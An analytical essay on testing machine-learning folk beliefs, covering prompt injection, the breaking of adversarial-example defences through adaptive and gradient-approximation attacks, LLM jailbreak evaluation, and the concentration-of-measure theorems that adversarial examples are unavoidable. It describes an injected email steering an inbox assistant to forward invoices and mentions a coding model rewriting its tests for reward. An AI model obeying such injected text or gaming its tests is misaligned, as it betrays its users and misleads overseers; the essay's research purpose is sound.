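# The value of formalizing what machine-learning practitioners believe about model failures

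## Practitioner beliefs about model failures and what testing them can change

People who build machine-learning systems, programs that learn their behaviour from data, share many beliefs about how those systems fail. One of the most common today is that prompt injection is unavoidable: anyone who can get text in front of a language model can eventually get the model to follow that text instead of its user. Engineers pick up such beliefs from broken systems, from talks and from each other, and most circulate for years before anyone proves them or tests them carefully. A folk belief is a claim about model failures that many practitioners hold from experience, without a proof or controlled test behind it. Formalizing a folk belief means stating it precisely enough to prove, refute or measure, and then doing so. This takes skilled work and often confirms what practitioners already believed,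 so it is fair to ask whether researchers do anything differently once they have a theorem or a measurement, and what they lose by carrying on without one.

Most cases relevant to these questions involve three kinds of failure. One is the adversarial example, an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model misclassifies it. The change can be too small for a person to see. For example, an image classifier might label one photograph a bus and another an ostrich, even though the two look identical.

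Reward hacking arises in training. Designers can rarely measure what they want directly, so they train the model on a proxy reward, a score that stands in for the true goal. The model then learns to raise the score in ways that do not serve that goal or that harm it. For example, a coding model rewarded for passing tests may learn to rewrite the tests.

Prompt injection is text in material a model reads, such as a web page or an email, that makes the model follow the attacker's instructions instead of its user's. An assistant that summarizes an inbox might open an email containing an instruction to forward recent invoices to a stranger, and follow it. Developers try to separate untrusted material from the rest of the context with delimiters and special markers. But the model still processes the whole context as text, and *An Empirical Study of Privacy Leakage Chains via Prompt Injection*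 (2026) explains that an attacker can write content that weakens or bypasses this separation.

### Four claims inside one belief

At the Infosecurity Europe conference in June 2026, Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a non-profit that catalogues software vulnerabilities, warned that prompt injection remains an "unresolved problem" in the architecture of generative AI (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*). This is a weaker claim than calling it unavoidable, because an unresolved problem may have a solution that nobody has found yet. In conversation people use the two words interchangeably, and "unavoidable" can mean at least four different claims, each of which needs its own test.

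The weakest claim is that attacks exist. Nobody disputes it, and it doesn't need a theorem because one working attack is enough to prove it. Many exist. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes four research teams breaking AI agents, models that act through tools such as a browser, in four different ways within ten days in July 2026.

A broader claim is that every current defence fails. To test it, researchers have to collect the defences and attack each with an adaptive attack, which they design with knowledge of the defence and tune against it. A static attack, taken from a fixed list without regard to the defence, is too easy a test because the developer may have designed the defence to resist the attacks on that list. The result applies only to the defences tested and depends on the skill of the attackers who took part. It does not show whether later defences would fail.

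Proving that every possible defence must fail requires an impossibility theorem, which shows that under stated assumptions no method of a certain kind can reach a certain goal. Breaking individual defences, however many, is not enough. A single defence with a proven guarantee would refute the claim that all defences fail, so whether the claim is true depends on what counts as a defence. A model that reads nothing from outside sources is perfectly safe from injected text but useless as an assistant, so a sensible version of the claim has to specify how much usefulness a defence must preserve.

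The final claim is that the architecture causes prompt injection, because a language model takes in instructions and data as one stream. The usual comparison is with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Simon Willison drew that parallel when he named prompt injection in 2022, as *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) recounts. Parameterized queries fixed the problem for databases by keeping the command separate from whatever the user typed, but natural language has no grammar that would allow the same separation. The direct test would be to build a model with separate channels for instructions and data, keep everything else as similar as possible, and see whether the attacks stop. A proof can also narrow the question, and *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in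 Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) contains one for models without enforced separation. Even if the architecture is the main cause, changing it might not stop every attack. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) raises this possibility, since false data can steer an agent into a harmful action, for instance through the values it passes to a tool, even when the agent follows no instruction from the attacker.

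Careful authors also move from a claim about current models to a claim about all possible models, sometimes within a paragraph. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* cites a measurement showing that current models keep no usable separation between instructions and data, and that neither prompting nor fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) reliably produces one. It then argues that nobody can enforce the separation inside the model at all, so it has to come from outside. That conclusion may well be right, but it includes models that nobody has built, while the measurement covers only existing ones.

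A company that thinks only today's defences fail should pay for better ones, but if it thinks no defence can succeed, it should instead limit the damage a hijacked agent can do.

### What a theorem can settle, and what an experiment can

A proof about all methods of some kind covers even those nobody has thought of, which no experiment can do. *Position* (Herrmann, Lange and colleagues, 2024), a paper on research methods in machine learning, credits formal proofs with certainty and deep insight, but notes that they very often rest on strongly simplifying assumptions and so explain complex real-world phenomena poorly. Anyone using an impossibility theorem therefore needs to check whether deployed systems meet its assumptions and whether anybody needs the goal it rules out. Even if perfect prevention of an attack is impossible, a failure rate of one in a million might be achievable, and a theorem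 about perfect prevention has no bearing on that rate.

Checking a proof by computer does not show whether the statement is worth proving, which a reader still has to judge. *Statistical Theory in the Age of Machine-Assisted Mathematics* (2026) rewrote five statistical arguments so that a proof-checking program could verify them. The conclusions of the original sources were true. The rewriting tied each condition to the step that uses it and turned up one condition with no basis in the sources. It also produced a set of tail bounds, which are limits on how likely extreme values are, that passed the checker but "said almost nothing". The paper reports that most of the effort went into setting up the frameworks in which the arguments take place.

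Experiments test real systems and measure the size of effects, such as how often an attack succeeds or how much a score drops. In a controlled experiment, researchers change one thing and hold the rest fixed so that they can tell a cause from a coincidence. In security, experiments can refute the claim that a defence works much more easily than the claim that it fails. A successful attack proves that the defence has a hole, but an unsuccessful one shows only that these attackers did not find a hole in the time they had.

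Experimental results also generalize poorly. Herrmann and colleagues point out that most comparisons between methods appear in papers that introduce a new method, and usually favour it. They cite work on survival prediction (forecasting how long patients live) in which almost any method, even a simple baseline, could reach almost any rank depending on the choice of datasets, performance measure and way of averaging. More fundamentally, nobody has defined the population from which benchmark datasets come, so it is unclear what a result on one collection implies about the next. Similarly, when researchers report that an attack works 5% of the time, that rate describes the collection from which they drew their attempts, and a criminal may draw from a different one.

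Many folk beliefs go untested for a long time partly because researchers have little incentive to test them. Preetum Nakkiran and Mikhail Belkin, whom Herrmann and colleagues quote with full agreement, described "a perceived lack of legitimacy" in machine learning for experimental work that neither proves a theorem nor improves an application. Reviewers ask such papers for better performance or theoretical justification. An experiment that only tests whether a common belief is true offers neither, and if it confirms the belief, the result also looks dull.

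### How to recognize a changed research direction

A research direction is what a field works on and how it judges results. It is easy to claim that a theorem or an experiment changed a research direction, but citation counts are weak evidence for this. An author can cite an impossibility theorem in the introduction and then propose another defence of the kind it rules out. Actions that require people to give something up are better evidence.

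Changes in evaluation rules are the easiest to observe. Reviewers, benchmark designers or competition organizers start to require a test they didn't require before, such as an adaptive attack on every new defence. Methods can also change, when researchers replace one family of techniques with another or aim for a weaker goal that the theorem doesn't rule out. Funding changes more slowly and is often hard to observe because companies seldom publish their research teams' budgets, but grant programmes and prizes leave a record. Changes in product design may matter most to the public. A company that takes the belief about prompt injection seriously might make its agent ask for confirmation before every payment, or bar it from sending email in any session where it has read an untrusted page.

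Each sign that a result changed practice needs a date, because a change that began before the result was published cannot be an effect of it. A change that began afterwards may still have another cause, such as an embarrassing breach or a new, cheaper tool. Practitioners may also have acted on the folk belief long before anyone formalized it, in which case the formal result can be correct and widely cited without changing what they do.

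### The dispute over alchemy

Machine-learning researchers argued publicly about untested lore in December 2017. Ali Rahimi of Google and Ben Recht had won the Test of Time award at NIPS, one of the field's main conferences, for an older paper, and Rahimi used the acceptance speech to criticize the field. Synced's *LeCun vs Rahimi* (2017) quotes the line that gave the dispute its name: "Machine learning has become alchemy." Rahimi's complaint was that the field relied more and more on tricks that work well in practice but that hardly anyone understands. *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018), a post on a theoretical computer science blog, likens this to cryptography before Claude Shannon and before Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman. The comparison favours Rahimi, since cryptographers eventually got precise definitions of what makes a cipher secure.

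Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who then led AI research at Facebook, replied in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*. LeCun found the word "alchemy" insulting and, more importantly, wrong. He argued that in the history of technology the artifact has almost always come before the theory, as the telescope came before optics and the steam engine before thermodynamics. He said theorists prefer simple phenomena and take up a complex one only when it has practical importance. As a warning, he recalled that researchers had dropped neural networks for more than ten years in favour of methods with proofs, despite ample evidence that the networks worked, because there was no guarantee that training would converge on a solution.

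Rahimi and LeCun disagreed less than the insult suggests. In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi agreed that alchemical methods speed people up, added that "Math for math's sake won't help", and asked for simple experiments and simple theorems, largely so that newcomers could learn what experts know by feel. In *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), Rahimi and Recht went further and wrote that the most important part of rigor was "better empiricism, not more mathematical theories". One of their own examples illustrates the point. The talk had offered three cases in which gradient descent, the standard procedure for training a network, behaved erratically. A colleague later traced one of them to a change in rounding, which had turned a setting of Adam, a popular training algorithm, from 0.999 into 1, an invalid value that causes divisions by zero. Rahimi and Recht conceded that this case, a software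 bug, was less serious than the other two.

LeCun's history is persuasive about inventions but less relevant to beliefs about failure. A telescope's owner finds out the same evening whether it works. People who believe that no defence can work may never try one, and people who hope the next patch will hold may keep patching, but neither group gets a clear result showing that it was wrong. The history of neural networks also supports LeCun less well than he allows. If his account is right, the field treated a missing proof as a proof of failure, which is a good argument against giving theorems too much weight. But the measurements that should have corrected the mistake already existed, and they changed few minds for a decade.

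*Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, a 2018 essay by Lipton and Steinhardt, describes how untested beliefs enter the literature when papers present speculation as explanation. One example is the 2015 paper in which Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy introduced batch normalization, a technique that rescales the signals inside a network during training. They attributed its success to a reduction in "internal covariate shift", a drift in the distribution of those signals, but never specified how to measure the drift. Another paper from the same year already called the problem "well known", and later work suggests that the explanation may be wrong. Steinhardt adds an example from his own work that is closer to model failures. In a 2017 paper, he, Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang stated that high dimensionality and an abundance of irrelevant features give an attacker more room to construct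 attacks, but they had run no experiment to measure the effect.

Lipton and Steinhardt criticize bad formalizing just as strongly. They borrow the economist Paul Romer's word "mathiness" for mathematics that impresses without clarifying. The paper that introduced Adam included a convergence theorem for convex problems, in which any local minimum is also a global minimum, although the paper was mainly about non-convex problems. Other researchers later found that the proof was wrong. A theorem can also become folklore once people forget what it states. Authors often cite the no-free-lunch theorem, which concerns the performance of learning methods averaged over all possible problems, to excuse methods without guarantees, but the theorem does not rule out methods with guarantees.

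*Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018) also describes a case that shows the harm of not checking. In 2018, Gábor Melis, Chris Dyer and Phil Blunsom re-examined a series of published improvements in language modelling and showed that the gains, which researchers had credited to new network designs, came from better tuning of settings. The LSTM, a design hardly modified since 1997, performed best when the models were compared on equal terms. Researchers had put effort into complicated architectures for which the evidence had never been good. As a modest remedy, the essay recommends analysing errors, removing one component at a time, and checking whether the result survives a change of settings. Its statement that "Insight does not necessarily mean theory" is close to what Rahimi and Recht had wanted.

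### How often the obvious turns out to be wrong

A finding can seem obvious even when it is false, which weakens the objection that practitioners are mostly right and that testing their beliefs spends money on the obvious. The sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld answered the same kind of objection in 1949, in a review of *The American Soldier*, which drew on wartime research into the attitudes of more than half a million soldiers, by the Social Science Research Council's count. He listed findings that seemed obvious, such as that better-educated men showed more neurotic symptoms than less educated men, and that Southerners stood the climate of the South Sea Islands better than Northerners. He then disclosed that each statement was "the direct opposite of what actually was found", in a passage that Grogan-Kaylor's *Everything Is Obvious Once You Know The Answer* reproduces. (Strictly, Southerners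 adjusted no better than Northerners, which is a missing difference and not a reversal.) In a later experiment by the psychologist Daphna Baratz, described in *Hindsight Devalues Science*, students read either a real finding or its opposite, and in both cases rated it as what they would have predicted.

*Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports that training agents on more injection attacks made them easier to hijack. Like Lazarsfeld's example, this is the opposite of what most people would guess. Zorz also warns that when a red team, the people who attack a system on its owner's behalf, finds many attacks, they may be the same attack repeated.

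Lazarsfeld picked the list for effect, so it can't be used to estimate how often testing overturns a belief. Research in software engineering comes closer to providing such an estimate. Enoiu, Malm and Gay (2026), in *Folklore in Software Engineering*, interviewed 12 practitioners in Sweden and reviewed the sayings of the trade, such as the legend of the developer who is ten times as productive as the rest. Following the writer Laurent Bossavit, they describe how repetition can lead people to accept such a claim as fact.

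Shrikanth and Menzies (2019), in *Assessing Practitioner Beliefs about Software Defect Prediction*, tested ten beliefs about where bugs occur against more than 300,000 file changes in 37 open-source projects. An earlier survey had collected 395 responses from practitioners on these beliefs. The data strongly supported two of the ten. The most popular belief, endorsed by 76% of practitioners, was that files with a complex history of changes tend to be buggy, but the data supported it less than a belief that only 30% endorsed. Many effects appeared in one release of a project and vanished in later ones. Shrikanth and Menzies think developers form their beliefs by learning something that was true of an earlier project and carrying it to the next.

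Shrikanth, Nichols and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Practitioner Beliefs about Software Engineering*, tested five older beliefs on records from 1,356 developers who had attempted the same ten tasks on a training course. They found support for only one, that quality and productivity go together. Course exercises of one or two hundred lines differ greatly from industrial projects, and beliefs about programmers are not beliefs about neural networks, so these proportions should not be applied to machine learning. In both studies, however, a belief's popularity or age was a poor guide to whether it was true.

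### What a test is worth

Confidence alone is therefore a poor reason to skip a test. Some tests are still a waste, and the standard way to identify them in decision theory is to calculate the value of information, which is how much the expected outcome improves when a decision can wait for the test result.

Suppose a field can spend its next few years on one of two projects. It can build filters that screen prompts before they reach the model, or redesign its systems so that a hijacked model can do little harm. The folk belief is that filters fail against adaptive attackers. If the belief is true, filters yield 2 units of benefit. If it is false, they yield 15, because they are cheap and require no changes to the products. Redesign yields 8 either way.

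A field that gives the belief 80% credence should expect 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 15 = 4.6 from filters and 8 from redesign. A perfect test would either confirm the belief, with probability 0.8, so that the field redesigns and gets 8, or refute it, with probability 0.2, so that the field builds filters and gets 15. The expected result with the test is 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 15 = 9.4.

The value of the test depends on what the field would have done without it. If practitioners act on their belief, they would have redesigned anyway, for a value of 8, and the test adds 1.4. If they profess the belief but keep building filters, the value without the test is 4.6, and the test adds 4.8. The second case is easy to imagine, because filters make for quick papers, customers ask for them, and redesign is another team's job.

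| | 80% credence | 98% credence |
|---|---|---|
| Filters, without a test | 4.6 | 2.26 |
| Redesign, without a test | 8 | 8 |
| Best choice after a perfect test | 9.4 | 8.14 |
| Worth of the test to a field that acts on its belief | 1.4 | 0.14 |
| Worth of the test to a field that keeps building filters | 4.8 | about 5.9 |

As credence rises, the last two rows move in opposite directions. If *p* is the credence, the test is worth 7(1 − *p*) to the field that redesigns and 6*p* to the field that builds filters. The first formula holds as long as *p* is above 7/13, or about 54%. Below that, filters are the better bet, so a field that acts on its belief builds them too. A test is therefore worth the most to people who are nearly certain but don't act on their belief, and almost nothing to people who are nearly certain and do.

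The field could have had most of that larger gain without a test, by switching to redesign on the strength of what it already believed. At 80% credence, the switch accounts for 3.4 of the 4.8 units, and only the remaining 1.4 comes from learning something. At 98%, it accounts for 5.74 of 5.88. A test can also get people to act on what they already believe, but an expensive breach or a strict reviewer might do that just as well. These figures also depend on the filter-builders acting on the result, and a field that can ignore its own 98% confidence may be able to ignore a theorem.

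Real tests are imperfect and cost money. A theorem may rest on assumptions that deployed systems do not meet, and a team of attackers may be too weak or too hurried to break a defence that a criminal would break. Suppose the test gives the wrong answer one time in ten, whether the belief is true or false. At 80% credence, its value to the field that acts on its belief drops from 1.4 to about 0.8, and if running the test costs more than that, the field should go straight to redesign. At 98% credence, the same test is worth nothing to that field, even if it is free, because a surprising result would still leave the belief about 84% likely to be true and redesign would still be the better choice.

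## The belief that every defence against adversarial examples gets broken

Many researchers expect any new defence against adversarial examples to be broken soon after publication. Between 2017 and 2020, small teams tested this belief unusually thoroughly by taking batches of published defences, attacking every one and reporting the results. The attacks broke most of the defences, but not all of them.

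Attacks on machine-learning models came before defences. Researchers had studied how to slip spam past filters since at least 2004, and in 2013 Battista Biggio and colleagues and, separately, Christian Szegedy and colleagues produced adversarial examples for neural networks. The usual method computes the gradient, which measures, for each pixel, how much the model's error would grow if that pixel were slightly brighter. The attacker nudges every pixel in the direction that raises the error, recomputes the gradient and repeats hundreds or thousands of times, keeping the total change below a limit. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small colour pictures in ten classes, a common limit is a change of 8 to each colour value, on a scale of 0 to 255. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model still labels correctly under the strongest attack anyone has tried within the limit.

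Early defences against adversarial examples failed. Defensive distillation, a training method from 2016, produced class scores so far apart that standard attacks failed. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner broke it the same year by dividing the scores by a large constant. By 2017 no defence had managed to classify adversarial examples correctly, so researchers tried to detect them and refuse to answer, which seemed easier.

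### Ten detectors in 2017

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from the first seven papers to propose them. They used three kinds of attacker: one who doesn't know a detector exists, one who knows everything about it, and one who knows its training method but has no access to the trained detector.

Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their designers believed, even against an attacker unaware of them. All ten failed against a fully informed attacker. One detector, by Kathrin Grosse and colleagues, caught 98.5% of attacks on handwritten digits when the attacker ignored it. When Carlini and Wagner attacked the classifier and detector together, they succeeded every time, and the average change to the image grew by only about 10%.

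These results also refuted a belief among defenders that adversarial images differ intrinsically from natural ones. One detector flagged images that looked improbable given the training data, but on CIFAR-10 the adversarial version looked more probable than the original 80% of the time.

The detector that resisted best switched off parts of the network at random and checked whether the answer stayed the same. Carlini and Wagner's first informed attack on it failed, and the detector still caught 60% of the adversarial images. They found that the quantity their attack was optimizing was hard to optimize, replaced it and succeeded 98% of the time. The new attack needed changes about five times as large on CIFAR-10, though people still could not see them. If they had stopped after the first attack, they would have reported that the detector worked fairly well.

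They advised designers to use strong attacks, show that an attacker who knows the defence still fails, test on more than handwritten digits and release their code. They admitted that much of this might seem obvious, but most of the papers they examined followed none of it.

### Obfuscated gradients in 2018

A year later, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined all nine defences newly accepted at ICLR, one of the field's main conferences, that were claimed, without proof, to resist a fully informed attacker. Seven owed their apparent strength to what the paper calls obfuscated gradients. They deprived the attacker of a useful gradient without removing the adversarial examples.

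A model with one input is enough to show how this happens. Let *x* be the brightness of a single pixel, from 0 to 1. The model computes the score 0.55 − *x* and answers "cat" if the score is positive and "dog" if it is negative. The image has *x* = 0.52, so the score is 0.03 and the answer is "cat". The attacker may move *x* by at most 0.05. The slope of the score is −1 everywhere, so the attacker knows that raising *x* lowers the score. After four steps of 0.01, *x* is 0.56, the score is −0.01, and the model answers "dog".

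Now suppose the defender rounds *x* to one decimal place before the model sees it. Every value between 0.45 and 0.55 becomes 0.5, which gives a score of 0.05, so the score is flat around the image. By the chain rule, the slope of the whole system is the slope of the model times the slope of the rounding, or −1 × 0 = 0. An attack that follows the slope therefore never moves from 0.52, and the defender records a success.

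But the rounded model is only as robust as the original. At *x* = 0.56 the input rounds to 0.6, the score is −0.05, and the answer is "dog", as before. The rounding switches from 0.5 to 0.6 at exactly 0.55, so the two models give the same answer on either side of that point. With one pixel, an attacker could discover this by trying a few values, but a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, too many to search without a gradient.

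Athalye and colleagues get around this by running the input through the real defence, rounding included, to get the score, but computing the slope as if rounding left the input unchanged. The rounding step then has a slope of 1 instead of 0. The overall slope is −1 again, and four steps take the attacker to 0.56, where the real, rounded model answers "dog". This works because a rounded value is close to the original, so the substituted slope points roughly the right way. One of the accepted papers, by Chuan Guo and colleagues, included almost exactly this kind of rounding among its defences, in the form of a reduction in the number of colour levels, and the method broke it.

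Defences can also make gradients unreliable in two other ways. Some add randomness, so a gradient computed from one random draw misleads the attacker. The attacker can get around this by averaging over many draws. Others pass the image through a long loop of computations, in which the gradient shrinks to nothing or explodes. For these, the attacker can rewrite the problem in terms of other variables or again use an approximate gradient. The designers of one randomized defence had dismissed a stronger attack on it as "computationally impossible", but Athalye and colleagues carried it out and reduced the model's accuracy from 32.8% to zero.

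They got past six of the seven defences completely and one partially. The other two were as robust as their designers had claimed, and both were forms of adversarial training. In this method, the designer attacks the model throughout training and teaches it the correct label for each adversarial image. Formally, training tries to minimize the model's average error when an attacker makes the worst allowed change to each image. The stronger of the two, by Aleksander Madry and colleagues, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

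The paper also lists five warning signs of obfuscated gradients. One is that an attack sometimes fails even when the attacker may change the image without limit. Another is that an attacker with access to the model's internals does worse than one without. Athalye and colleagues cautioned that the signs might miss some cases. Other researchers nevertheless began to treat the absence of all five as proof that a defence was sound, without testing that assumption. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) complained about this in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*.

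### Thirteen defences that had already faced adaptive attacks

By 2020 nearly all papers proposing defences tested them against adaptive attacks, up from a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017, according to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020). Tramèr and colleagues still got past all thirteen defences they tested, which came from the leading conferences ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. One protected speech recognition, and the rest protected image classifiers. The designers of twelve of the thirteen defences replied and confirmed the results.

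Most of these attacks needed no new technique. One defence combined several networks trained to make different mistakes, and its designers reported 48.4% robust accuracy. Tripling the step size of the standard attack cut that accuracy to 26%, and running the attack for 250 steps cut it to 10%. Repeated runs and a second type of attack brought it to zero. The original evaluation had stopped too early, after ten steps. Other designers had copied an adaptive attack that broke an earlier defence but had not adapted it to their own.

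| Defence | How it works | Reported robust accuracy | After the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | Turns each colour value into a row of ones and zeros | 80% | 30% |
| PixelDefend | Moves the image towards a more probable one | 46% | 9% |
| *k*-winners-take-all with adversarial training | Keeps only the strongest signals in each layer | 50% | 0.16% |
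| Error-correcting codes | Combines networks that each answer a yes-or-no question | 57% | under 5% |
| Mixup inference | Averages the answers for blends with other images | about 57% | 43.9% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training | Trains one attack-resistant detector per class | 55% | 37% |

The first two rows come from Athalye and colleagues and the other four from Tramèr and colleagues, all on CIFAR-10. The last two defences kept much of their accuracy under attack. Almost all of mixup inference's remaining accuracy came from the underlying model, which had 42.5% without the defence. Tramèr and colleagues had expected asymmetrical adversarial training to survive, because its designers "seemed to have done everything right". Its weakness was that the designers had tested it with an attack that also tried to fool detectors it didn't need to fool.

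Across the three papers, the attackers got past 30 of 32 defences. This is strong evidence about defences published at good conferences with experiments but no proofs. The sample isn't random, since Tramèr and colleagues chose defences that each illustrated a different idea, although they reported every one they chose. The 2018 study also left out two accepted defences with proofs. So the folk belief is false as usually stated, and a more accurate version is that designers almost always overestimate defences that only they have tested. Whether any classifier could avoid adversarial examples altogether is a question for theorems about their inevitability.

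### What changed in the field

The clearest effect was on how defences are evaluated. Adaptive testing went from almost unused to nearly universal in three years. This coincided with the first two attack papers and with *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences by Carlini, Athalye and colleagues. Tramèr and colleagues credit "community efforts and guidelines" for the improvement. They are not neutral, since Carlini is an author of all three attack papers and of the guide, but the timing fits and no other cause is obvious.

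Adaptive attacks take expert labour, so researchers also wanted a standard test that anyone could run. Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced one, AutoAttack, in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020). It runs four different attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as broken if any attack succeeds. Using different attacks helps because some models defeat one by accident but rarely all four. The fixed settings also prevent designers from weakening the test through bad tuning, which was a problem with the ten-step evaluation.

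AutoAttack became the standard test for *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard that Croce and colleagues introduced in 2021 with more than 120 evaluated models. They knew that designers might start to build defences against AutoAttack itself, so they also asked outsiders to submit adaptive attacks. The worry is reasonable because, as Tramèr and colleagues put it, someone can build a weak defence to stop any given attack. AutoAttack had been used to evaluate four of the thirteen defences they studied, and in two cases it only partly succeeded where their hand-made attacks broke the defence completely. AutoAttack also can't be applied directly to detectors.

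Defence methods changed too, though the attack papers contributed less to this. Adversarial training is now the most widely studied family of defences. Researchers also put more work into certified defences, which come with a proof that no change to the input below a certain size can alter the answer. One well-known example is randomized smoothing, by Cohen and colleagues in 2019. The model classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common answer, and the margin of that vote determines how large a change the answer can withstand. Adversarial training and certified defences both existed before the 2018 attack paper, but the attacks eliminated competing defences, many of which had reported better numbers.

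### Robust accuracy in 2026

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares all 186 adversarially trained models on four RobustBench rankings with ordinary models, which RobustBench does not list. The table gives the most robust model on each of three image collections. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, and ImageNet has 1,000 classes of larger photographs. The attacker can change each colour value by at most 8 steps in the two CIFAR collections and 4 in ImageNet.

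| Collection | Most robust model, under attack | Same model, no attack | Best ordinary model, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 75.3% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 44.8% | 75.1% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet | 62.1% | 78.8% | 91.0% |

An attacker can therefore still fool the most robust CIFAR-10 model on about a quarter of the images, with changes that are hard to see. That model is also almost six points less accurate on unaltered images than the most accurate model available. Part of that gap comes from differences in network design. When Bunzel compared robust models only with ordinary models of the same design, the robust models were less accurate by an average of about 8 points on CIFAR-10, 14 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet.

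The newest model on these rankings dates from 2024. Progress may have slowed, or researchers may have lost interest in the problem as they moved to language models.

### Did better testing make models safer?

A sceptic could conclude from these figures that the testing achieved little. Researchers spent years showing that defences fail, and small changes to small pictures still defeat the best models. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen from 47% in 2018 to 75% under nearly the same limit, though the comparison is rough because the attacks differ. But adversarial training produced that gain, and it might have come without the attack papers.

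The testing did prevent bad choices. In 2018, someone going by the published figures would have picked thermometer encoding with adversarial training, at 80% robust accuracy, over adversarial training alone. The combination's real robust accuracy was at most 30%, compared with 47% for the simpler method, so they would have lost at least 17 points and made the system more complicated. Similarly, *k*-winners-take-all cut an adversarially trained model's robust accuracy to almost zero. Researchers who can't recognize such defences will build on them, and some of the rise from 47% to 75% probably depended on knowing which method to improve.

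The tests did much less to stop people from proposing weak defences. Three years after the ten detectors were broken, leading conferences were still accepting defences that a longer run of a standard attack could break. Designers had come to treat an adaptive attack as a requirement for publication, but they had little reason to make it strong, since breaking their own defence might keep their paper from being published.

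It is also unclear whether anyone needed this particular kind of robustness. A real attacker doesn't have to keep each colour value within 8 steps, so passing this test would not have made a model secure. Researchers chose the limit because it was easy to state and measure, and because a model that fails even this test can hardly be safe against attackers with fewer restrictions.

### Why language models are harder to test

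That limit gave researchers an exact target, and they have nothing comparable for language models. Rando, Zhang and colleagues, including Carlini and Florian Tramèr, argue in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025) that researchers have moved from a problem they could not solve to several that they can't properly define.

An attack on an image classifier succeeds if the change to the image is small and the label is wrong. A jailbreak, which is a prompt that gets a model past its safety training, succeeds if the output is "harmful", a term nobody has defined formally. The attacker can also write anything in the prompt, and some successes are trivial, such as getting the model to repeat a harmful sentence that the user supplied.

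Searching for attacks is also harder with language models. An attacker can make a pixel very slightly brighter but can't change a word very slightly, so gradients help much less. Automated attacks reliably beat human ones on image classifiers, but Rando and colleagues report that people working by hand still find worse failures in language models than algorithms do. This matters for measuring robustness, because a standard suite like AutoAttack is only as informative as the automated attacks in it. When researchers attacked twelve language-model defences in 2025, they included human attackers.

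The results are also difficult to score and reproduce. Researchers often use another language model to judge whether an output is harmful, and a defence that filters its outputs with the same model would get a perfect score by definition. Researchers also can't tell from a single accuracy figure whether a defence refuses every request. Companies update their models without notice, so a second team may not be able to repeat an experiment.

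The paper considers several objections. One is that the old problem was a toy, and that researchers are struggling now because they have finally taken on real security. Another is that stopping a jailbreak should be simpler than classifying images, since the model only has to avoid certain outputs in every context. The paper answers that an attacker can split a forbidden request into innocent-looking questions, so it is still hard to say what the model must avoid. A third objection is that newer models are harder to attack. The paper replies that this may be true of typical attacks, but that the worst case has barely improved. However, it also argues that nobody can measure the worst case reliably, and if that is right, nobody can be sure that it has barely improved.

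They propose separating two kinds of work. A paper that warns of a real danger can show an attack on a deployed system without defining harm precisely. A paper that aims at scientific understanding should pick a narrow, formal problem, as image researchers did with the 8-step limit, so that others can check whether a new method beats the last one. The version for ICML 2026 has a blunter title, *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*. The 2025 version warned that another decade of work "may fail" to produce meaningful progress, and the new abstract changes this to "may be failing".

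## The theorems that adversarial examples are inevitable

By 2018 attackers had broken so many defences that some theorists suspected no classifier could avoid adversarial examples. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues cited this record as their motivation for *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?* (2018), which proved that for certain kinds of data, every possible classifier has adversarial examples for almost every input. If photographs were data of this kind, most research on defences would have been pointless. Other researchers then measured collections of real images and found them very different from the data the theorem requires.

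### Concentration of measure

The theorem rests on a geometric fact called concentration of measure. In some spaces with many dimensions, any region that isn't tiny lies close to almost every point. This doesn't happen in three dimensions. Extending the Earth's southern hemisphere north by 0.1 radians, or about 640 km, produces a region that covers 55% of the surface, so the other 45% is more than 640 km from the southern hemisphere.

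Now take a sphere of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions, the number of colour values in a CIFAR-10 image. The squares of a point's 3,072 coordinates add up to 1, so a typical coordinate has a size of about 1/√3,072, or 0.018. One of these coordinates is the point's height above the equator. A step of 0.1 is more than five times the typical height, so extending the southern half by 0.1 covers nearly the whole sphere.

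The same holds for any region that covers half of the sphere, because a half-sphere grows less than any other region of the same size when both expand by the same distance. This result is called the isoperimetric inequality. A ragged region has a longer boundary, so it gains more.

### The proof for a sphere

Suppose every image is a point on this sphere and a classifier labels every point. Pick a class, say "cat", that the classifier assigns to at most half of the sphere. If there are two or more classes, at least one meets this condition. Let ε be the largest distance the attacker may move an image.

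1. The points that the classifier does not call cats cover at least half of the sphere.
2. Extend that region by ε. By the isoperimetric inequality, it becomes at least as large as an extended half-sphere, which leaves out at most √(π/8) · exp(−(*n* − 1)ε²/2) of an *n*-dimensional sphere.
3. A cat image is safe only if the classifier labels it correctly and no point with another label lies within ε. All safe images are therefore in the part left out.
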